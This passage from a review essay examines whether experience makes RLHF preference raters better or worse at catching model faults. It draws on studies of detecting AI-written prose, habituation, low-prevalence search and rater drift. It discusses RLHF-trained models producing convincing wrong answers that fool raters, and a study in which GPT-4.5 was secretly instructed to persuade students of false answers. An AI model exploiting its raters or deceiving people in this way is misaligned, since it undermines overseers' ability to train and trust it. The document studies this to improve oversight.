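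The number of judgments each rater makes varies widely. Anthropic's busiest helpfulness raters would have spent nearly 120 hours on comparisons if each took a minute and a half, the upper estimate for its red-team work. That is about 35 times as long as the average participant spent in the study by Wen and colleagues. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 raters, however, averaged perhaps 20 to 30 judgments each, far fewer than the HREF raters made.

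Contact with staff or researchers is just as uneven. Anthropic's regular raters could discuss hard cases with staff every day, and Wen and colleagues describe nothing comparable. But the debaters at New York University worked alongside the researchers, which is closer contact than any developer has described.

Time limits and incentives also complicate any comparison. Laboratory participants often work to a fixed time limit. Wen and colleagues paid theirs extra for correct judgments, whereas OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first while they produced the InstructGPT training data. In that respect, the participants had a better chance than many professionals of rejecting a well-written but false answer, yet they still approved most of the wrong answers that the RLHF-trained model gave in the reading task.

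Comparing laboratory participants with commercial raters therefore cannot isolate the effect of experience. If Anthropic's regular raters had caught more errors than the participants in the reading task, the cause could have been their hours of practice, the staff's advice, the way Anthropic chose them, or a model that was worse at making wrong answers convincing.

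## The view that experience makes raters harder to fool

In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants approved many more wrong answers after RLHF, but each of them had judged only ten practice items before starting. People who rate answers for a living might do much better. The argument goes like this:

1. A model's faults recur. If it invents a website in one answer, it will probably invent others.
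2. Working raters see these faults again and again. Anthropic's busiest raters probably read more than 9,000 answers each for the helpfulness data alone.
3. Guidelines and colleagues name the faults, so raters don't have to discover them alone.
4. People get better at telling similar things apart when they do it repeatedly.
5. Experienced raters therefore catch faults that newcomers miss, and studies of newcomers overstate how far a model can exploit working raters.

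The average HelpSteer3 rater made only 20 to 30 judgments, so not every rater gets thousands of examples. But the argument depends most on the claim that raters improve with practice. The best evidence for that comes from a related task, telling machine-written text from human writing.

### Readers who can spot machine prose

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people through Upwork to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the 60 articles in the first test, half came from publications such as *National Geographic*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Five of the readers often used chatbots for writing or editing. The other four used them rarely, never, or only for other kinds of work.

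| | Little experience of AI writing tools | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 52.5% | 3.3% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The less experienced readers flagged human-written articles almost as often as machine-written ones, so they could barely tell them apart, but they were nearly as confident as the frequent users. Frequent users caught more machine-written articles and wrongly flagged fewer human-written ones. If they had only been more suspicious, they would have flagged more of both, so they were better at telling the two apart.

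The two groups relied on different cues. Inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They also thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically correct sentences, when the reverse was true. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed lists that always had three items, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way.

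Russell and colleagues ran five such tests on the frequent users, with 300 articles in total, and the majority verdict was wrong only once. But even these readers missed some obvious patterns. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 40 articles, included someone called Emily or Sarah, and only one of the five readers noticed.

Professional knowledge of a subject seems to help much less than familiarity with AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

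### What feedback adds

Russell and colleagues never told their readers which answers were right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested the effect of giving people that feedback. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o the other, and both continued the same text. Participants tried to pick the human passage and rated their confidence. A randomly assigned group saw the right answer after every pair, while the rest saw only their overall result at the end.

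Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't, where guessing would give 50%. Only the feedback group improved during the session, with the odds of a correct answer rising by about 5% from one pair to the next. They must have got better at telling the texts apart, because every pair contained one text of each kind and becoming more suspicious of everything wouldn't have raised their scores.

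Average confidence was about the same in both groups. In the feedback group, people who felt confident were usually right, but people without feedback did worst when they were most certain, and their accuracy fell below 50%. One cause was that participants tended to assume the more readable passage was the human one, although they found the machine's passage more readable about 70% of the time. Feedback weakened this assumption. Some people in the group without feedback kept using a bad strategy throughout and were wrong more often than right.

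Unlike Russell and colleagues, Milička and colleagues found that people who used AI often were no better at spotting AI text than those who rarely did. The results can be reconciled, because Milička and colleagues asked how often people used AI for any purpose, whereas the successful readers in Russell and colleagues' study used it for writing. One of the four unsuccessful readers in that study used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations. Milička and colleagues' Czech passages were also much shorter than the articles Russell and colleagues used, so they offered fewer clues.

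People who edit a chatbot's drafts also know where each draft came from, so their ordinary work resembles the feedback condition. They may have succeeded in Russell's tests because they had already received feedback outside the tests, so their success doesn't show that people can learn this skill without it.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that readers of news items became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgments, and do not mention any feedback. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, so participants could have improved their scores just by answering "machine" more often. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. If 1,054 participants each judged at least five items, they made more than 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

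Short training has had modest effects. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people received either advice about useful cues or labelled examples with explanations, and only the examples made a significant difference. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports accuracy of about 55% after such training.

### Judging colleagues by the overall pattern

Companies that supply OpenAI with contractors depend on people to recognise machine prose. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes an internal document for contractors who review other contractors' work, partly to catch those who used AI to do it. The document bans AI detection tools as unreliable and instructs reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The signs it lists include repetitive words, heavy use of dashes, and work finished very quickly.

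This is good evidence that the companies trust practised readers, and that colleagues help each other learn. In Slack channels, contractors post passages and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But that answer is normally another contractor's opinion, so a group could become more confident and unanimous without becoming more accurate. The same document tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the people they accuse, because an explanation would help them avoid detection. That makes sense for enforcement, but it also keeps wrongly accused contractors from correcting the reviewer.

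The advice to judge the whole pattern fits Russell's results, since frequent users' false alarms often came from human articles that contained words such as "delve". The case for using people instead of software has weakened. One commercial detector, Pangram, already matched the majority verdict of Russell's five readers. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a September 2026 evaluation by Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could compete with commercial detectors at recognising machine-written prose.

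### Recognising a machine is different from catching its mistakes

A rater who compares answers for months could learn a great deal about how models write, but would learn much less about which of the models' statements are false, because nobody tells the rater which ones are.

Knowing a model's style can still help raters notice some faults. The models in Russell's tests had to include quotations from relevant experts, and the frequent users mentioned quotations in 22% of their explanations, often because they sounded fake. An invented quotation is a fault as well as a sign of AI authorship, and a reader who notices that every quotation sounds alike has a reason to check whether the speakers exist. But OpenAI's newer o1-Pro tended to name real people, which makes invented quotations harder to spot. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, which they say was not a significant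 cue for their readers.

Style can also mislead an experienced rater. Someone who has come to dislike the word "testament" might mark down an accurate answer that contains it, and the reward model would learn to penalize the word.

Studies that look directly at errors mostly compare experts with crowdworkers rather than experienced raters with new ones. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), both groups judged answers whose faults the researchers knew. On accuracy, crowdworkers' judgments gave short correct answers an Elo score of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955, a gap that means the correct answers would win about 51% of the time. Experts were good at identifying the errors, though they missed some. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that crowdworkers were less likely to find factual errors in assertive answers. When a model wrote less assertively,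 crowdworkers thought its error rate had gone up, while experts found that it had gone down.

Some people catch errors that others miss, but these comparisons can't show that practice is the reason. The experts may have known more, spent longer on each answer or checked more claims.

Evidence about flattery is limited. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked with one chatbot that agreed with them readily and another that didn't, and half said they noticed no difference. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how some ChatGPT users create their own feedback to check for flattery. They ask about things they already understand, such as the quality of their own writing, or compare ChatGPT's replies with those of other models and older versions, or with books and search results. Because this evidence comes from users' own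 accounts, it can't show how often they are right or how much flattery they miss.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether practice helps people recognise manipulation. Twenty-five psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents used a list of 20 techniques, including flattery, to label dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again.

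| | First round | Repeat round |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per dialogue | 6.56 minutes | 5.86 minutes |
| Certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement among everyone (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |

Participants became faster and more certain, but the small rise in overall agreement could easily be due to chance. A language model learned slightly more from the later labels than from the earlier ones. However, Markiewicz and colleagues had no right answers to check against and tested the model on labels by the same 25 people, so the later labels may have been more typical of the group without being more correct. They think practice may have made participants more competent, especially the experts, and participants' written comments did become more detailed. But the clearest change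 was in confidence, and in Milička's experiment the people without feedback were most often wrong when they felt most confident.

### Learning without an answer key

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to resist a model that keeps giving them false information. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. For each student, the model argued for either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

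In the third experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly and with high confidence. The model always argued for the wrong answer.

| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students persuaded, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Students persuaded, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the model that had misled them. Without feedback, four false arguments in a row made them no more resistant than four true ones did, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students said afterwards that the unreliable model had been wrong more often than the reliable one, but they had followed both equally readily. Raters who chose answers with dead links may likewise have suspected the links and chosen the answers anyway, or they may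 not have suspected the links at all.

These results challenge the view that exposure alone makes raters harder to fool, but they don't fully support the view that feedback does. Students may have learned only whether to trust this particular model. In the first experiment, all the students got feedback, and the model's last argument could be for a true or a false answer. It persuaded them 82% of the time when the answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the students had learned to tell good arguments from bad.

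Feedback about a reliable model may even make people easier to fool. Among students whose model had always been right before, the final argument, which was false, persuaded 67% of those who had seen the correct answers and 38% of those who had not. Commercial models are right about most simple questions, so accurate feedback could make raters less careful and more likely to miss a rare mistake.

Real raters get much more practice than four conversations. Older research on advice also offers some hope. Jones and colleagues describe two studies in which people learned which advisers were better without seeing the right answers. People can spot a very bad guess, such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution, without knowing the correct year. Raters probably learn from obvious faults, such as a chatbot claiming to have a son. But in Jones's experiments each wrong answer came with a fluent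 explanation, which is also what makes the egg answer persuasive.

Most preference work gives raters little feedback, partly because many comparisons have no agreed right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites this as one reason ordinary quality checks work poorly on preference data. The problem is smaller for facts than for taste, because a developer can include items with known errors and explain the mistakes afterwards. OpenAI explained some practice items to its summarization raters, so the method is feasible.

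Raters can also get some feedback by checking claims themselves. If eggs keep for one week according to one answer and four weeks according to the other, at least one answer must be wrong, and a quick search may show which. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who had search results were better at detecting a model's false claims. A rater who checked regularly would also gradually learn which kinds of claim tend to be false, though raters who are paid by the task may not have time to check.

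Raters may also learn from being told about faults instead of discovering them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, including the RLHF stage, while 133 others watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or pick a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for those who did the role-play. Participants' previous experience with AI made no clear difference. The role-play reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so it may have made people warier in general instead of better at recognising manipulation.

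### Experienced people who were good to begin with

Russell's frequent users were not typical. In a pilot, one person who edited machine-written text every day scored almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and tested them on five unusually hard articles. Six of the ten failed to qualify because they got fewer than four right. The other four joined the person from the pilot, and four of these five scored 90% or more on the full set of 60.

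The researchers also chose these readers partly for their scores in the first test, so the 92.7% is higher than a fresh group would have scored. A fairer measure comes from a new set of articles, with machine versions written by Claude. The same five people caught 94% of the machine versions and wrongly flagged 10% of the human articles. They were clearly skilled, but that may be because they had a talent for spotting machine text, or because they cared enough about language both to become editors and to notice such things.

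Developers also select raters. If they keep those who catch errors, the remaining raters will be harder to fool than newcomers even if nobody has learned anything, and laboratory studies would still overstate the problem. But the benefit depends on what developers select for. OpenAI mainly looked for agreement with its researchers and Anthropic for good writing, and neither directly tests whether someone notices false claims.

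If raters improve with practice, it makes sense for a developer to keep them for a long time. If the good raters were good from the start, a first-day test containing known errors would find them sooner. Finding out which is true requires measuring the same raters over time.

### Models that outgrow the old clues

Two of Russell's readers did worse when the model changed. One relied heavily on the words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude. When the model was Claude, this reader's catch rate fell from 97% to 80%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 30%. The other caught every Claude article but only 17% of those by o1-Pro. That model used more contractions and slang, which the reader took as signs of a human author.

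Russell and colleagues then asked all five readers which clues they used, compiled the clues into a guide, and told o1-Pro to write articles that avoided them. The reader who had trusted informal language caught none of these articles. The other four still caught between 87% and 100% of them, though the group was less confident than before.

Training on raters' choices can have a similar effect. When raters consistently mark down suspiciously exact figures, the model learns to produce fewer of them. It might stop inventing evidence, which would be an improvement, or it might just write "nearly all" instead of "97.3%" and keep the false claim about eggs, which raters would then have to spot without the clue. The programmers in Wen's study faced something like this, since training removed the obvious bugs they looked for but left other errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that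 evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

Long-serving raters see every new version, so they can learn new clues as the old ones disappear. A team can also cope better than one person. Russell's five readers paid attention to different things. In the first o1-Pro test, where people had written half of the 60 articles, their majority verdict was right on 59. It was right on all 60 in the test with disguised articles. Most InstructGPT comparisons lacked this protection because only one person judged each.

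### Raters who leave the judging to a chatbot

Practice can improve a rater's judgment only if the rater does the judging. Cox interviewed three contractors doing OpenAI work. All three said reviewers must not use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and another admitted to using AI for "a little boost". A fourth person, who had worked for several AI companies, sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer.

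Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. That policy may work well for written feedback, where reviewers can look for AI-written prose, but they can't check a choice between two answers this way. A rater could ask a chatbot which answer is better, copy its choice and add a short reason in their own words.

Using a chatbot might even be a good choice, since one with web search could find that the egg storage tests don't exist. But it might also get the same things wrong as the model under review, and the rater would gain little practice either way. If the chatbot also caught the errors in seeded items, the rater's scores would look like those of someone who had learned a lot from experience.

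## The view that raters get used to the model's habits

Experience could also make raters easier to fool. Someone who has read 9,000 answers from one family of models has met the same friendly openings, confident tone and suspiciously exact figures over and over. The case that this does harm has five parts:

1. A feature that appears in nearly every answer stops standing out. A rater may pause at the first unsourced "97.3%" and read straight past the five-hundredth.
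2. When both answers share a fault, a comparison can't penalise it.
3. Repeated phrasing starts to feel normal, or even true.
4. Tired raters fall back on shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer.
5. Long-serving raters therefore let more faults through, and training rewards the model for keeping them.

The second point is correct, but it applies equally to new and experienced raters. If both answers about boiled eggs cite invented storage tests, neither a new rater nor one with a year's experience can penalize the invention unless they may edit the answers or reject both.

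The third point relies on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement as truer after seeing it before. Experiments on this effect usually repeat the claim itself, whereas a rater mostly sees a repeated style attached to different claims, so the effect may not carry over. It would apply more directly when one rater reads several answers to the same prompt, as the InstructGPT raters did. If five of nine answers include the false claim that eggs keep for four weeks, the rater reads it five times in a few minutes. But this could happen on a rater's first day, so it doesn't depend on experience.

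### Four ways to miss a fault

Raters might overlook more faults over time for several reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Mechanism | What changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The rater responds less to a feature after seeing it many times | The rater misses that feature but still catches unfamiliar faults. A break, or a change in how the feature looks, restores some attention. |
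| Declining vigilance | The rater's attention flags during a session | The rater misses faults of every kind late in the session and recovers after a rest. |
| Rare faults | The rater stops expecting a fault that seldom appears | Misses become more likely as the model improves, for new and experienced raters alike. |
| A moved standard | The rater expects more, or less, of a good answer | The same answer gets a different grade, but may keep its rank against other answers. |

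Of these mechanisms, only habituation depends mainly on how many similar answers a rater has already read. Vigilance depends on the length of the shift, and the rarity of faults depends on the model. A rater's standard may depend on every chatbot they have used, at work or at home. Evidence for these other mechanisms can therefore show that raters miss faults without showing that long service is the cause.

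### Warnings that people stop heeding

The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), 102 students downloaded and reviewed phone apps over three weeks. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started.

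At first, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing design rejected 76%. The average student had seen just 71 warnings, about 26 of them dangerous. Students still rated the dangerous permissions as very worrying (6 out of 7), so they hadn't forgotten the rule or stopped caring about the risk.

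Some of the decline could have come from students learning that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. Nothing bad happens to a rater who rewards an invented link, either. But Vance and colleagues assigned the two designs at random, so the gap between 55% and 76% is good evidence that monotony itself caused some of the decline.

In a second experiment, 15 people looked at warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Their eyes paused on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.4 times on the last. The experiment included new images every day to separate a weaker response to familiar images from general tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight. In the app study, too, the odds that a student would reject a dangerous app were about twice as high after at least a day without warnings, although the estimate is imprecise.

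People can also get used to a warning by seeing harmless things that look like it. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings that looked similar. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. If the same applies to rating, a rater who has seen hundreds of genuine web links could pay less attention to an invented one, since both look the same on the screen.

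Rating differs from these tasks in ways that could make habituation weaker. A security warning is a fixed box with one meaning, and the students had a single rule to apply. A rater reads new text every time, and each invented statistic appears in a different context. That variety may help raters stay attentive, as the changing designs did. Raters may still get used to features that hardly vary, such as "Great question!" or a steady tone of confidence, because these are more like the fixed warning.

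### Tired or distracted raters

Attention can also fail within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 small photographs in order. Overall accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One worker improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered. This worker passed the hidden attention checks, so a developer relying on them would have missed the dip. The researchers chose this worker because of the unusual curve, so the example doesn't show how common such dips are.

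*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for fatigue in seven people who each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words, rating them on six qualities. The researchers plotted the time each person spent on each pair, in order. They report that one of the seven, a professional reader, kept a steady pace and showed no sign of rushing. But steady timing is weak evidence of steady attention, and 60 pairs is far fewer than the thousands that Anthropic's busiest raters completed.

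Speeding up isn't good evidence of carelessness either. Three people labelled the mood of tweets for *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and they began to give the same label in longer runs, which could mean that they had fallen into a rhythm. But they spent about the same time on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about, and the researchers concluded that speed and quality changed independently. Meta's Llama 2 raters also got faster with practice, but this alone doesn't suggest that they got worse.

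Tiredness is a reason to limit shifts, but it has little bearing on the effects of long tenure. After a night's sleep, a rater in their sixth month should be no more tired than a newcomer, unless the work has become so dull that their attention drifts sooner.

### Faults that have become rare

Airport screeners and radiologists search for things that rarely appear. Experiments imitate this by asking people to find a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and varying how often it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original study, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

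*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, so they needed much more evidence before they would report a target. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. If the same is true of raters, replacing experienced raters with new ones wouldn't help.

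The effect matters more as models improve. Suppose that Wolfe's figures applied to invented statistics and that a rater who missed one always chose the answer containing it. When invented statistics were common, raters would choose the sound answer 93% of the time, and a reward model trained on those choices would score the flawed answer about 2.6 points lower. Once they were rare, raters would choose the sound answer 70% of the time, and the gap would shrink to about 0.8. Users would still see fewer invented statistics than before, but training would do less to discourage the remaining ones.

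A comparison could offer some protection, because the rater has to choose. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect came back when other researchers added a yes-or-no question afterwards. Asking raters which answer is more likely to contain an invented fact would resemble the first experiment. But developers usually ask which answer is better overall, and a rater who no longer expects invented facts can answer that based on tone or length.

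These experiments also complicate the argument for feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of the feedback confirmed that they had been right to report nothing, which taught them to expect nothing. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's false final argument persuaded more students when feedback had shown them that the model was reliable.

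Without feedback, the shift can reverse. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, which Caruso and colleagues discuss, people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they applied it more broadly. A rater who seldom sees an invented statistic might likewise start to mark down figures that are merely rounded. In visual search, however, removing feedback has mostly weakened the original effect and has not reliably reversed it.

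People can also grow complacent with automated aids, checking a system less because it is usually right. In their course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) give an example from an experiment in which workers checked answers that an AI had filled in. The AI suggests 523 for a company's emissions, but the figure in the table beside it is 533. They warn that such suggestions can bias workers towards accepting them, but give no effect size. Preference raters don't normally start from a suggested verdict, though those who secretly ask a chatbot which answer is better do.

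Mind wandering may link rare faults to declining vigilance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, raters may miss faults after a long run of good answers partly because they are bored.

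### A standard that moves

Exam boards worry that essay markers will become harsher or more lenient as they work through a pile of scripts. To catch this drift, some boards mix in scripts that senior examiners have already marked. Essay marking is more like rating AI answers than searching bags for weapons is, because it involves judging prose. But most markers grade one essay at a time. Raters in an early version of OpenAI's 2019 task also gave scores instead of comparing answers, and the scores drifted. When a rater compares two answers side by side, becoming harsher or more lenient towards both need not change which one they choose.

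A study of people judging chatbots supports this distinction. Voters on Chatbot Arena can choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learn which models they were judging only afterwards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, and went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall in those pairs.

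New voters explained only part of the trend. Individual voters also became harsher over time, by about 1.9 points a month. The later people joined, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points per month. Within a given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers. The trend remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the kind of prompt and changes to the website.

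This is the best direct evidence on how judges of chat models change, and it counts against a simple version of the habituation view. Voters came to reject older models more often, but they should have rejected them less often if they had got used to those models' faults. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models had raised people's expectations, much as Bai and colleagues suspected of Anthropic's raters. The votes can't show whether people had higher standards or were noticing more faults.

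The ranking was more stable. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start, and the share of ties on unchanged pairs didn't rise. So the growing number of "unsure" ratings in the Llama 2 data is easier to explain by answers becoming more alike than by people generally becoming less able to tell them apart.

Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers who follow no guidelines, so paid raters may change in other ways. Chen and colleagues also tracked voters by network address, which more than one person can share. They inferred which model was stronger from the votes themselves, so the ranking would look stable even if the same polished falsehood fooled every voter throughout.

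For developers, the risk is mainly in absolute judgments. Nvidia's raters had the option to reject both answers as invalid, Meta's safety raters labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and Project Lily's contractors decide whether a reply contains too much "AI-speak". Such labels may reflect different standards if they are collected a year apart.

The order of items can shift a rater's standard over much shorter periods. Eckman and colleagues warn that a label can move towards the previous item or away from it, and advise researchers to give each rater a different random order. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect on Arena and found that seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next.

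### People who disagree with themselves

Evidence of gradual change in preference ratings is hard to find, partly because the ratings are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They often did not prefer the same answer again if they had first called it "slightly better", and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

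Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical participant in PRISM, a large collection of ratings, gave conflicting scores to more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In PluriHarms, which concerns harmful content, the figure was about a third. In Markiewicz and colleagues' study of manipulation, people's repeat labels only modestly matched their first ones (0.44 on average, where 1 is perfect). Experts were more consistent than non-experts (0.51 against 0.39).

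None of these studies shows that people get worse with practice. A rater may change a verdict because they understand the task better, are in a different mood or saw little difference between the responses. A developer who finds that a rater judges differently in the sixth month should first check how much that rater's judgments varied from week to week.

### Stressful work as a possible cause of drift

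Working conditions might also change raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this "rater state bias". They propose that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement, unconditional approval and a long stretch of sympathy before any advice. A rater could reach this state after moderating violent content for the same supplier, or through preference work itself when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

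This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no ratings that test it. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that much less is known about people who compare answers. They say the hypothesis would be weaker if ratings stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for the topic, the model version and changes to the guidelines.

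Their most direct prediction is that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they prefer answers that give unconditional approval. Only a developer or supplier could test this, because the test requires raters' individual work histories. Outsiders could instead check whether models write in the predicted style. The proposed audit would collect at least five answers from every model to each of 200 prompts, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts. If the style appeared only in conversations about distress, that would fit the hypothesis, but a company might equally have trained its model to sound that way on purpose.

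The first planned trial would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available model, only to test whether the measurements work. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the preference stage of the model's training, so even a clear result would not be evidence about the strain on human raters.

Shared conditions could also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1. Together they provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the size of any lean in their judgments harder to estimate, but it doesn't create the lean.

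### What breaks, rotation and seeded items can fix

Rest helps with tiredness, and a day away from familiar warnings partly restores attention to them. Moving raters between tasks should slow habituation for the same reason, as long as the new task doesn't show them the same kind of prose. In the app study, the overnight recovery was too small to stop the decline over three weeks, so a developer worried about habituation would need longer breaks or more variety.

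New raters haven't yet got used to a particular model's habits, but bringing them in solves less than it seems to. Both professionals and novices seem to become less ready to report rare targets, and Arena's newcomers arrived with higher standards. The developer also loses whatever each departing rater had learned.

Seeded items can counter the effect of rarity by making faults seem more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project by Wolfe's team that tried seven changes to a search task. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find the rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

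Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets through the task instead. They had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary images. One group also got 50 extra images, all containing a T, and learned right after each response where the T was. A second group got a single block of 50 extra images, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already use a similar system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

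Seeding mainly helped students find targets like the seeded ones. When they had to look for both T and O, seeding mostly Ts helped them find Ts more than Os. Developers who add answers with dead links might therefore make raters better at noticing dead links without helping them notice invented figures or subtle errors of reasoning. A later experiment suggested that the extra targets worked mainly by making targets seem more common, so feedback may not be essential. The seeded items also need to look like current model output, which OpenAI's 2019 test items did not.

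To correct for changes in raters' standards over time, a developer can keep having them judge some old material. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from each model's results, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This corrects for drift that affects all the models alike, but it can't make raters notice a fault that they now overlook in every model.

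### Repetition can irritate instead

People who often meet a habit may keep noticing it, and some come to hate it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. The phrase was about seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019, and more frequent still in papers the researchers generated with recent GPT models.

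Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost no uses from 2019 annoying, but about one in ten from 2026. They seldom agreed on which ones, yet each was annoyed at least once by about half of the 2026 papers. One of them reported that labelling had made them notice the phrase more, which is the opposite of habituation. But both had noticed the habit before they started and expected recent papers to annoy them more, so they are not typical readers.

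A rater who finds the model's habit irritating would mark it down more heavily with experience. That could stop a verbal tic from spreading, but the rater might also reject a correct answer because of one tiresome phrase. The irritation would not help the rater notice a false claim in a sentence without the phrase.

Irritation with the habit doesn't seem to have kept it out of training data so far. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that human and model raters in open preference datasets favour answers that contain this kind of contrast. They suggest that the contrast looks careful in a single answer and grates only when it keeps recurring, an effect that can't be measured by comparing two answers. Their evidence for this explanation is mixed. The contrast was no more common in Tülu 3 8B after preference training than before, although the commercial models they tested used it heavily.

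## The view that guidelines matter more than experience

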